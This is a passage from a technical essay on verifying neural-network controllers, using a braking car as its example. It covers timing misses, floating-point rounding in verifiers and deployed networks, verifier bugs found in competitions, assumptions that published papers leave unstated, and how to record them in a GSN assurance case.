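Analysts can reduce the computation by sampling patterns instead of enclosing all of them. In *Statistical Verification of Controllers under Timing Uncertainties*, Xu and colleagues guess the largest deviation from a few random patterns, test the guess on many more, and raise it whenever they find a larger deviation. In a five-step example, the first guess was 0.0482, and a further pattern gave 0.3157, the true maximum. The test's confidence level applies to patterns drawn by the analyst's own random procedure, but real misses may cluster. For example,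 a crowded street may give the perception software more to process just when the car most needs to brake.

All of these methods assume that the processor and its scheduler keep deadline misses within the limit. A timeout can enforce that limit. If the car's proof allows two misses in a row, a separate circuit could apply full braking when the controller misses a third, and the verifier would then have to cover that emergency stop too. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026), a study of robot control software, recommends that developers state their timing assumptions and test the controller's behavior under timing disturbances, as well as fail-safe mechanisms such as timeouts.

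## Numerical soundness of the verifier and the deployed controller

The induction treats the controller π and the surrogate N as exact functions of real numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every operation, so a single trained controller exists in three forms:

- The exact network uses the trained weights with no rounding. The theorem is about this network.
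- The verifier's network is the rounded computation from which the verifier gets its limits.
- The deployed network is what the chip in the car computes, perhaps with fewer digits or with its sums in a different order.

The argument applies to the car only if the limits contain the exact network's output and there is a bound on how far the deployed network's output can differ from it.

### Four numbers in three orders

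Suppose the controller's last operation computes the brake command by adding 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100. The exact sum is 0.8. The table shows what a computer gets if it keeps three significant digits.

| Order of addition | Rounded result | Limits with outward rounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 − 100 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 100 − 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.8 | exactly 0.8 |

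In the top row, 100.4 rounds to 100, the second 0.4 disappears in the same way, and the car doesn't brake. In the middle row, 100.8 rounds to 101 and the car brakes fully. With four digits, every order gives 0.8.

Single precision, the 32-bit format common for neural networks, keeps about seven digits, while double precision keeps about 16 and half precision about three. In single precision, an error this large would require terms in the millions that almost cancel, which is unusual in a trained network, but smaller errors occur in nearly every layer.

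The right-hand column uses interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the calculation. Outward rounding rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact sum, but it doesn't always contain the result the deployed chip computes. If the verifier adds in the order of the bottom row and the chip adds in the order of the top row, the verifier correctly returns 0.8 but the car gets 0.

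Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the deployed network's order of operations, precision and rounding, but that it can fail if the order is unknown or varies.

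### Proofs that deployed networks contradicted

Researchers have studied numerical soundness mostly with image classifiers, where the property to prove is that no image within a small distance of a given one gets a different label. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning one designed either to prove a property or to return a counterexample. They took 32 images from each of two data sets and ran the networks with five implementations of the same layers, 320 cases in all. In 82, they found an image that contradicted the verifier's claim. An implementation that uses a faster but less accurate algorithm accounted for 32 of the 82.

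They had adjusted the images so that each proof only just succeeded, which means 82 in 320 isn't a failure rate for ordinary images. But proofs that only just succeed also occur in reachability, because a verifier that keeps splitting boxes of starting states until they pass will end up certifying some boxes right next to unsafe ones.

A looser verifier, CROWN, proved the property for 29 of the 32 original images from one data set and for none of the adjusted ones, so its slack prevented false proofs on those images. Slack does not always prevent them, because Jia and Rinard could get false proofs from CROWN too when they could choose the network's weights.

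Szász and colleagues also chose the weights, making modified versions of a digit classifier whose behavior depended on the arithmetic of the computer running them. They gave these networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. Most configurations ran in double precision on a CPU, two ran on a GPU, and one used single precision. The researchers also ran the networks that were sensitive to the order of operations in eight deployment environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two kinds of hardware and two batch sizes (the number of images processed at once).

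| Network sensitive to | Environments where it misbehaved | Verifier configurations that detected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Precision | either single or double, by design | 0 of 10 |

Changing the batch size from 1 to 10 raised the accuracy of one of these networks from 0.11 to 98.11 percent, with the library and graphics card held fixed.

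No one would train such a network by accident. The results show that the verifiers' guarantees don't extend to deployment, but not how often an ordinary network would violate them. Deliberate tampering is little threat to a carmaker that trains its own controller, but more of a threat to one that buys trained weights from a supplier.

### A bound that covers the deployed arithmetic

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adds the missing allowance to a fast robustness check. Let m be the margin by which the winning label's score exceeds a competitor's, and let L be the exact margin's Lipschitz constant. In exact arithmetic, the label is safe within a distance ε if m is greater than Lε for every competitor. The new condition is

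m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where m is now the deployed network's margin. E₁ bounds its rounding error at the given input and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. A larger L couldn't replace these terms, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The argument therefore passes from the deployed network to the exact one at the nearby input, uses L there, and passes back at the given input.

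To calculate the rounding errors, Murray bounds the gap D between the deployed and exact outputs one layer at a time:

D after the layer ≤ α × (D before the layer) + β

Here α is close to the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and β is the rounding error the layer itself adds. For a layer with n inputs, β is roughly (n + 1)u times the size of the weights times the largest input size, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. The recursion has the same form as the one for model error, with layers in place of time steps.

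The bound holds for any order of addition within a layer's sums, so it covers the ordering problem in the table of sums. It assumes standard rounding to the nearest value and an input that the format can represent exactly. It also requires that no number overflows, which the method checks. The activation functions must not introduce rounding, which permits ReLU (replacing negative numbers by zero) and clipping but excludes tanh and sigmoid. The theorem can therefore apply to a brake controller that clips its command to keep it within range, but not to one that uses tanh for this purpose. It also does not cover fused operations or specialized accelerators.

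The reduction in certified inputs varies a lot between tasks. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray could certify. The last column also uses measurements from running the network in double precision.

| Task | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | With measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
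| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

Network size doesn't explain the poor result on photographs, because a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters. The allowance caused no loss in double precision, but the method certified no inputs in half precision.

Murray also looked for contradictions to an older certifier that works in exact arithmetic and whose code has been formally verified. For normally trained networks, Murray found them only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search over certified test images at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3 found none. Murray then changed the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit classifier was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the old certifier still certified 9,549 test images,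 but the search found contradicting images for 24 of them. On the clothing and photograph tasks, the search contradicted 2.5 and 7.9 percent of the certificates, respectively.

So rounding is probably negligible for an ordinary single-precision controller. The layer-by-layer bound can show whether a particular network is an exception, which an exact-arithmetic proof can't do.

### The controller's arithmetic and the surrogate's

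Rounding in the deployed controller can change the braking command. If the command is always within ρ of the exact network's, the engineer accounts for rounding by adding ρ to the actuation allowance A. With ρ = 0.0001, rounding changes the braking car's speed by less than 0.00003 m/s per step, and the addition is 1/500 of the existing allowance of ±0.05. In half precision, the unit roundoff u is 8,192 times as large as in single precision, so the same bound would rise to about 0.8, most of the command's range.

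Between 32 and 64 m, half precision can represent distances only in steps of about 3 cm. Converting a distance reading to this format can therefore shift it by up to 1.6 cm, and the sensing allowance should include this error.

Quantization, which restricts weights and intermediate values to a small number of levels, can remove the ordering problem because integer sums are the same in any order if they don't overflow. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks to make the verifier and the deployed network agree exactly. But quantizing a network changes the function it computes. For example, storing a distance between 0 and 60 m in eight bits gives steps of 0.24 m. The proof must therefore be about the quantized controller, or A must include a worst-case bound on the difference between the quantized and original controllers.

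The surrogate's rounding matters because the proof and the error bound have to refer to the same function. The verifier encloses the exact surrogate, but the engineer measures the one-step error with a rounded version. If the two versions can differ by up to σ, E has to grow by σ. The rounding can't affect the braking unless an onboard program uses the surrogate to fill in missing readings, because otherwise the surrogate isn't installed in the car.

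In single precision, the rounding error in a predicted distance between 32 and 64 m is at most 0.000002 m, which is negligible against the 0.01 m allowance. In half precision it can reach 0.016 m, more than the whole allowance. Predicting the change in distance, about 0.75 m per step at 15 m/s, and adding it to the old distance in higher precision reduces the error to 0.00024 m. An engineer who quantizes the surrogate to speed up verification has to measure E again with the quantized version.

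### Rounding in a long reachability computation

Rounding in the verifier can make the tube too narrow. Suppose the verifier computes the distance limits in single precision and rounds them to the nearest value. Each limit can then be 0.0019 mm too tight after one step. Over the benchmark's 238 steps, these errors add up to less than half a millimeter if they don't grow, but with the growth factor L = 1.05 from the earlier recursion, they could reach 4.2 m. In double precision, the worst case is less than a hundred-millionth of a meter. These figures count only one rounding per step, and evaluating a network involves many more.

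Outward rounding at every operation solves this problem, because any growth then widens the tube instead of making it wrong. The verifier PyRAT uses rounded intervals. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. CORA and NNV also analyze closed loops, so this assumption can directly affect proofs about controllers.

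Accounting for rounding can also make a verifier almost useless. GPUPoly, which runs on graphics cards, has a single-precision mode that covers single-precision networks. In Murray's comparison, this mode verified at most 0.02 percent of test images as both correct and robust on four of the five image tasks. The double-precision mode, for double-precision networks, verified between 41 and 74 percent on the same four tasks. Those classifiers are large, and accounting for rounding should reduce what can be verified much less for a small brake controller.

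### Proofs that a second program can check

Some verifiers support their claim that no counterexample exists with a certificate that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits and lists multipliers at the end of each branch.

One step of the braking car shows how the multipliers work. Suppose d is at least 30, v is at most 15.3, and the next distance, d − 0.05v, is at or below 0. Written as inequalities, these are

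−d ≤ −30

v ≤ 15.3

d − 0.05v ≤ 0

When the three inequalities are multiplied by 1, 0.05 and 1 and added, the variables cancel and leave 0 ≤ −29.235, which is false, so no state satisfies all three. The checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel and that the number on the right is negative. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out these conditions for such certificates.

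*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has the checker do this with exact fractions, so neither a bug nor a rounding error in the solver can make it accept a false proof. The engineer still has to trust the checker and the translation of the network into inequalities. The result also applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so the deployed controller still needs the allowance ρ.

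Formally verified software further reduces what has to be trusted. *TorchLean* (2026) formalizes neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, and *FloatLib* (2026) provides verified floating-point arithmetic in the same system. But a proof about a method doesn't automatically cover the program that runs it. Murray checked the theory in another proof assistant, Rocq, but the certifier used in the experiments is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The older verified certifier needed tens of hours of exact arithmetic to prepare the photograph network. The Python program took 19.5 seconds, using double precision and tracking the rounding error.

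### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier can use a sound method with correct rounding rules and still contain a programming error. The safety argument needs a separate premise that the verifier is implemented correctly, because an allowance for numerical error doesn't cover bugs.

Such errors are hard to notice when no one knows the right answer. At VNN-COMP 2023, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of image transformers. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 206 test cases, across 26 networks, with known counterexamples that the usual searches don't find. It exposed bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

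Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the other five had 14 or fewer each. Not all of these are false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. On the 60 soundness instances, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one.

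A clean record is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because the organizers can usually penalize a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox reports a property as proved when the outputs it has sampled and optimized show no violation. Its own description calls such results unsound, yet it reported 204 of them and received only two penalties of any kind. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the transformer benchmark on which Marabou had gone wrong. The next best tool reported 123, and no tool found a counterexample. The scores don't show whether ACT's result is a real advance or another bug.

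The runner-up was vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 instances in the main track with no recorded errors. This is encouraging for AI-written verifiers, but the same limitation applies.

An engineer can test a tube for bugs by simulating many runs of the surrogate with the controller and checking that each run stays inside. ACT's software similarly compares sampled runs with computed limits. If a run leaves the tube by more than rounding can explain, the test has found an error, but the hidden counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues show how much sampling can miss.

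### Errors in converting the network

The verifier and the car usually load the controller from different files, so the safety claim also assumes that both files describe the same network. Suppose the training program divides distances by 60 before passing them to the controller, but the file exported for the verifier omits this step. The verifier then analyzes a controller that receives 30 where the deployed one receives 0.5. Both programs run without errors, but the proof does not apply to the deployed controller.

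Problems can also come from the file that states the safety property. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's original property format had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted subtly different inputs. A new version with a formal grammar addresses this. To judge counterexamples, the organizers run the network in one fixed version of a standard program. They record a counterexample separately if it satisfies the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because tools' results can legitimately differ slightly near a boundary.

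For the braking car, the engineer can run the verified file and the deployed program on the same recorded readings and compare the commands. A difference larger than ρ means the conversion is wrong or the rounding bound doesn't hold. This comparison would catch the missing division at once, but it would miss an error that occurs only on readings no one tried.

Repeating the proof with a second verifier helps most if the tools share little code. SuperSimple, for example, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could lead both to the same false proof.

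## Which assumptions published guarantees leave unstated

An engineer who builds on a published proof has to find out which of these premises its authors addressed and which they left to the reader. Li and colleagues collected the broadest evidence on this question by reading 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 about cyber-physical systems (machines under software control). Of these, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, the monitoring and correction of a system while it operates.

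### A count of stated assumptions

They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand. For each assumption, they recorded its source passage, the guarantees it supports and any stated consequences of its failure. They then gave it one or more of 14 tags, which they developed by comparing passages instead of fixing them in advance. To check consistency, they coded a sample of 10 to 20 percent twice.

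The 423 assumptions received 637 tags, and the percentages below are shares of those tags.

| Category | Share | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modeling | 53.8% | Mathematical form of the model (35.5%), its fidelity to the plant (14.3%), neural components (about 4%) |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Fixed tools such as simulators (10.0%), environment and other agents (7.1%), faults, human behavior |
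| Physical | 18.7% | Starting or operating set (6.0%), timing, actuation, physical dynamics |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing, perception |

More than half of the assumptions, about 226, are tagged as being about the model's mathematical form. Timing, sensing, perception and actuation each account for less than 6 percent. Sensing and perception together have about 54 tags, roughly one for every two papers.

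Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, accounting for 27 percent of the guarantee tags. Although a missed obstacle can cause a crash, perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay as an example of an explicit sensing assumption. Its safety proof assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing.

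Many of the systems contained neural components, but few papers stated explicit assumptions about them. Most treated a network like any other smooth function. The assumptions that did appear typically concerned properties set in training, such as a bounded Lipschitz constant.

Li and colleagues make four recommendations to authors:

1. State whether the guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, report the shape and size of the starting set and how sensitive the result is to its size.
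2. State the conditions on sensing and perception, such as limits on noise, dropouts and latency, and show how the result changes when they are tightened or relaxed.
3. Report basic numbers for each network, such as a Lipschitz bound, a calibration error or the limits of its operating domain.
4. Name each source of randomness and give it its own risk level, in the form Pr over data [ Pr over runs [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

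The tube calibrated on 199 drives with the 195th score already has the fourth form, with α and δ both 0.05. The first recommendation is sensible, but the paper that makes it also treats dependence on the starting state as a gap in the safety literature, and for some systems that dependence is unavoidable. The braking car, for example, has starting states from which no controller can avoid a collision, so a true safety claim has to exclude them. None of the four recommendations covers actuators, the controller's own timing or computer arithmetic.

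### How much the count can support

A low share of tags for a family of links doesn't show that papers omitted that family. Suppose a paper states one assumption from each of the five families and ten more about the mathematical form of its model. Sensing then accounts for 1 of the 15 assumptions, about 7 percent, even though the paper omits none of the families.

The shares also don't show how many papers needed each type of assumption. A paper about a thermostat, for example, doesn't need a perception assumption. To measure omission, someone would have to find the papers whose loops contain a camera and count how many state an assumption about it. Li and colleagues have released their tagged database, which makes this count possible.

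The survey lists several other limits. The tag for a model's mathematical form may also have been applied to assumptions about sensing, perception or networks, and some papers build timing or perception into a larger model without stating those assumptions separately. Page limits may explain some omissions. The survey excluded real-time scheduling research, which must partly explain the low figure for timing. Its search terms probably favored modeling and verification over perception and deployment.

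The survey's percentages also may not hold for proofs about learned plant models, because it covers cyber-physical systems in general, including many with known plant equations.

### Five papers against five families

The table adds detail that the percentages leave out. It covers five papers from 2021 to 2026 that analyze loops with learned dynamics or a learned camera, and classifies each by its formal problem, theorems and experiments. "Absent" means the formal problem treats the link as perfect, with no term for an error in it. For timing, that means fixed steps, commands that take effect immediately and no check between samples.

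| Paper | Learned part | Model | Sensing | Actuation | Timing | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and Liu | Dynamics | Assumed openly | Absent | Command limits only | Proved for one approximation | Absent |
| Mazouz and colleagues | Dynamics | Assumed: network plus Gaussian noise | Absent | Command limits only | Absent | Absent |
| *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* | Dynamics | Measured in simulation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
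| Geng and colleagues | Camera | Assumed: known equations | Measured in simulation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Camera | Assumed: no disturbance | Distance measured in simulation, true speed assumed | Command limits only | Absent | Failing runs rechecked |

Each of the five papers addresses the link that its learned component creates and passes over most of the others. All three papers on learned dynamics assume that the controller receives the exact state. The five papers were hand-picked, so they can't represent the literature as a whole.

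Papers differ considerably in how they state the scope of their guarantees. Wei and Liu warn that their control "may be unsafe for the actual dynamics under model mismatch". Akinwande and colleagues open their limitations paragraph with "Our guarantees hold for the surrogate system". Geng and colleagues define the safety property on the surrogate's trajectory and mark every surrogate state with a hat to distinguish it from the real one. Mazouz and colleagues name only a computational limitation in their conclusion: "A bottleneck to our approach is the discretization step", meaning the division of the state space into regions. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* describes its verification as working "under any model errors", although its theorem requires starting states drawn independently from one distribution.

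A guarantee can cover a link in the argument without stating it separately. If an engineer calibrated the conformal method on recordings of a real machine, with an independent and accurate record of the true state, the measured errors would include the effects of that machine's sensors, brakes and uneven timing. The experiments used simulators, however, so the published error bounds account only for the effects the simulators modeled.

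In other cases, the formal problem can include an error, but the published guarantee assumes none. Akinwande and colleagues use a general definition of a closed loop that includes a set of disturbances to the state's rate of change. In both of their case studies this set contains only zero, which they state briefly in an appendix. The allowances used earlier for the braking car, 0.01 m and 0.02 m/s per step of 0.05 s, could be included in this set as disturbances of up to 0.2 m/s and 0.4 m/s². An actuation error of 0.05 would add 0.27 m/s² to the second. The verifier would then have to run again, and some of the 6,536 verified cells would probably no longer pass.

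Their one precaution about arithmetic, repeating failing simulated runs in higher precision, also guards only against the less important error. It keeps rounding from marking a safe cell as unsafe, but not from marking an unsafe cell as safe.

The only proof about timing is in an appendix by Wei and Liu. Their controller replaces the safety condition with a linear approximation at each step, and they bound the resulting error and tighten the condition to compensate. The bound applies to the motion the network predicts from one sample to the next, so it doesn't cover the vehicle's motion between samples. It also doesn't cover the time the controller takes to choose a command, which the formal problem treats as zero. In their tracking tests, choosing a command took 0.36 to 1.24 s on average, depending on the network. At its top speed of 2 units per second, the modeled vehicle travels between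 0.7 and 2.5 units in that time, on a field 20 units wide.

### A specification and a simulator that disagreed

Writing a link down can expose an error that testing would miss. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) worked on a public case study in which a neural network controls a car in a single lane and must not hit the car ahead. The case study came with a written specification and a highway simulator.

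The first step was to prove a theorem from the specification. Suppose the car starts with enough room to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The brakes may deliver anything between a stated minimum and maximum. If the controller acts at least every T seconds and chooses only accelerations that the proof permits, the two cars never collide, however long the trip. The theorem also gives a condition that a verifier can check for any particular network.

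Prebet and colleagues found mismatches when they tried to apply this condition to the networks supplied with the case study. They found the first by examining the networks by hand. The action "brake" slows the car in the specification, but in the simulator's default setup it lowers a target speed by 5, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed toward that target. If the car's speed is 10 and its target is 20, "braking" changes the target to 15 and the car speeds up.

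Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose actions set the acceleration directly. The verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which this network could choose an unsafe action. Simulations from those regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's usual traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538. They trace the failures partly to two more mismatches. The simulator always delivers full braking, although the specification allows weaker braking, and the other simulated cars rarely brake hard. When the car ahead made an emergency stop and the network's car had the weakest permitted brakes, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that replaced unsafe actions prevented all of these crashes.

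A second network, trained with frequent emergency stops and a fixed braking force, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in those regions produced thousands of crashes. In 221 of the simulated cases, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. The simulator's time step caused these crashes, through the same kind of discretization error as in the braking benchmark. They disappeared with a finer step, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network's own actions remained.

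Two of the mismatches concern actuation and one concerns timing. All three are between two descriptions of a car, so they exist before either description is compared with a physical car. A surrogate trained on the simulator's data would have learned the simulator's meaning of "brake". Its test error could be tiny, and a proof about it could be correct, even though that meaning differs from the specification's.

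Prebet and colleagues chose their formal model over the simulator throughout, but they add that the simulator won't always be the one that is wrong. They could justify their choice by the written specification, which many projects lack. Their results also don't establish whether the model or the simulator is closer to a real car.

### Why links go unstated

Some links in the safety argument belong to another team, because the people who design a controller often don't choose the camera, the brakes or the processor. Wei and Liu note that a robot's safety depends on all its components, including perception and planning, then focus on control. Even Li and colleagues, whose subject is assumptions, excluded scheduling, security and human interaction for practical reasons. This division of labor is reasonable as long as someone is responsible for the interfaces. If the control team assumes a reading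 every 0.05 s and the platform team promises an average interval of 0.05 s, each may believe that the other has covered the late readings.

Other assumptions seem too obvious to write down, or are hidden in the notation. Defining a controller as a function from states to actions assumes perfect sensing without using the word "assume". Similarly, Geng and colleagues rule out changes in lighting simply by defining the camera as a function from states to images. Li and colleagues searched for passages with a wide range of cues, such as "given" and "provided that", but a function's definition needn't contain any of them, so they may have missed some of the strongest assumptions in the papers they surveyed.

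Some conditions are also hard to express. A limit on sensor noise can be written as one inequality, but "the lens is clean" or "tomorrow's drives resemble the calibration drives" is much harder to formalize. Li and colleagues tried to formalize every assumption and recorded which elements of a formal language each one needed. Probability, distributions and statistics together made up 14.1 percent of these elements, temporal logics 3.0 percent and references to neural components 1.7 percent. Most of the rest was ordinary algebra and logic. Li and colleagues consider existing languages for specifying assumptions too weak for cyber-physical systems. I give this reason less weight than the other two, because the empty disturbance set shows that authors also leave out links they have notation for.

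Such omissions are defensible because a paper about a method need not make any claim about deployment. Wei and Liu set out to compute safe controls efficiently for a learned model, so they tested on the learned model. On a real vehicle, a collision could have come from the method or from a poor model, and it would have been harder to tell which. Benchmarks also need fixed conditions. If Akinwande and colleagues had added sensor errors to the braking problem, nobody could have compared their count of verified cells with the earlier one.

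The defense holds when a paper states what its theorem is about, and is weaker when the conclusion drops that qualification. Mazouz and colleagues write that "we can guarantee safety for various standard reinforcement learning problems", but their guarantees are for noisy networks that imitate those problems. This is true even for a pendulum whose equations they print in an appendix.

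## How an assurance case should record the assumptions

An engineer who wants to put the braking car on the road has to persuade someone that every link between the proof and the car holds, including any that a paper left to its readers. The usual way to do this is with an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A surrogate proof is only one piece of evidence in an assurance case, and the argument must separately state the premises that connect the proof to the car.

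### The parts of the argument

Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering association, maintains the definition of GSN, and its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) lists six basic elements.

| Element | What it contains | Example for the braking car |
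| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A claim that is either true or false | The brakes deliver the command to within 0.049 |
| Strategy | How lower claims support the one above | Induction over the control steps |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Report on 99 test stops |
| Context | Scope or definitions | Dry, level road |
| Assumption | A statement deliberately left without support | Customers fit approved brake pads |
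| Justification | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy | The written proof of the induction |

One kind of arrow links a claim to what supports it, and the other attaches context, assumptions and justifications. No claim may support itself, even through a chain of other claims.

An assumption attached to a claim or strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it, so the wording has to specify when the assumption holds. Otherwise a reader could think a condition meant only for the start applies to every step, which is the mistake Selvaraj and colleagues found.

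SCSC also warns that the notation only documents an argument and doesn't establish that it is true.

### Where the formal proof belongs

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, separates formal verification from the case around it. Verification establishes that one formal model is consistent with another, typically an implementation with a specification. Other parts of the case have to show that

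- the model of the implementation matches the real one,
- the formal specification expresses what the rest of the case means by "safe",
- the verified versions are the versions in use,
- the verification method and its tools are sound, and
- the assumptions hold.

For the braking car, the first item covers the model, sensing, actuation and timing links, and the fourth covers most of the arithmetic link. The second item is new. The verifier checks that d stays above 0, but a car that stops a centimeter from a pedestrian meets this condition, and few people would call that safe. The assurance case therefore needs a separate claim that the condition is the right one.

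Rushby also argues that the interior steps should be simple conjunctions that logically entail the claim above them, while the lowest claims concern evidence about the real system, and logic can't settle them. The interior of a surrogate proof is unusually strong because the induction entails its conclusion, so reviewers should spend most of their time on the evidence for the premises.

### Assumption or claim?

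The main choice in writing the case is whether to leave a link as an unsupported assumption or make it a claim with its own evidence.

An assurance case has to assume some claims, because the evidence for any claim depends on further claims. To test the range sensor, an engineer needs a more accurate instrument, and then needs evidence that the instrument is accurate. Adelard, which makes software for writing assurance cases, notes that an explicit assumption can indicate uncertainty or show that another party is dealing with the claim. The controller's designers, for example, can't collect evidence about the brake supplier's factory. Stating an assumption can also mislead readers less than supporting a claim with a weak test report, since they may treat any claim with evidence attached as settled.

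A statement can be an assumption in one branch and a claim in another. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues present a case for an artificial pancreas. A neural network predicts blood glucose, and a control algorithm sets the insulin dose. The branch about dosing assumes that the predictions are safe to use, and a second branch argues that they are. The case has no such branch for the glucose sensor or the insulin pump. The paper assumes in its text that both have been examined adequately, but its diagram for the controller omits this assumption. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but a reviewer who saw only the diagram would miss it.

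One argument for recording the link between the model and the physical system as a claim is that the notation doesn't allow evidence beneath an assumption. If an engineer has measured the brakes in 99 stops, the assurance case can include those measurements as evidence for the link only if the link is a claim.

A claim can also show where evidence is missing. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) use a statistical method that assumes successive uses of a network are independent and have a constant probability of failure. They include the effect of these assumptions as a claim to assess, although they consider justifying the assumptions an open problem. In GSN, an author can mark such a claim with a hollow diamond to show that its argument is intentionally undeveloped.

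Turning an assumption into a claim supported by evidence is a small technical change, and most of the work is finding the evidence. In the data format that underlies several assurance-case notations, SCSC represents an assumption as a claim whose status is "assumed".

For a surrogate proof, the argument for recording assumptions as claims is stronger, because a failure in any of the five families can make the conclusion false and an engineer can collect evidence about all of them. A bare assumption makes sense if someone else supports the statement in another document and the record names that person. If nobody has evidence yet, an undeveloped claim is more accurate because it shows that work remains.

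### A record for each link

A box in a diagram holds one sentence, which is too little for a reviewer to check a link. Each link should have a record with eight fields:

1. The exact statement, with units, and whether it holds at the start or at every step.
2. The domain of validity.
3. The source of the bound.
4. Whether the bound is proved, statistical or a matter of judgment.
5. The owner, meaning the person or team that has to keep it true.
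6. What happens if it fails.
7. How anyone would notice.
8. Which changes cancel it.

The last field is easy to neglect, but Rushby's account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows why it matters. The aircraft had a system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down in rare maneuvers. Boeing originally designed it to act only when both the wing's angle to the airflow and the measured g-force exceeded set limits. Boeing later extended MCAS to less extreme maneuvers and removed the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could trigger the system in routine flight. This appears to have happened in both fatal crashes. As far as Rushby knew when he wrote, the software met its requirements, but the redesign had removed a condition that made the original version fairly safe. Reviewers who consulted a record of that condition would have had a reason to repeat the analysis.

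The records below use invented figures and are for the braking car, in the cell of starts near 30 m and 15 m/s. Suppose the engineer trained the surrogate on measured braking force, so the brakes need their own entry. The engineer then recorded 99 stops on a test track with the final controller. For each statistical entry, the largest error in those stops bounds the error in a new stop from the same source with probability at least 0.99.

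| Link | Statement | Domain of validity | Source of the bound | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | At every step, the next d is within 0.008 m and the next v within 0.019 m/s of the surrogate's prediction | d up to 31 m, v up to 16 m/s, applied input 0.5 to 0.8, dry and level road | Largest errors in 99 stops | Statistical, 99% of stops |
| Sensing | At every step, the distance reading is within 2 m and the speed reading within 0.1 m/s of the true value | Daylight, stationary obstacle, d up to 31 m | Same stops, compared with reference instruments | Statistical, 99% of stops |
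| Actuation | At every step, the applied input is within 0.049 of the command | Commands from 0.58 to 0.72, both brake circuits working, brakes already on at the start | Same stops, from measured braking force | Statistical, 99% of stops |
| Timing | Every control period lasts 50 ms to within 0.1 ms, and the car never rolls backward | Released software and processor, level road | Scheduling analysis and vehicle design | Proved, given a judged limit on computing time |
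| Arithmetic | The deployed command is within 0.0001 of the exact network's, and the tube contains every state it should | Single precision, released compiler | Rounding bound and a second verifier | Rounding proved, verifier's correctness judged |

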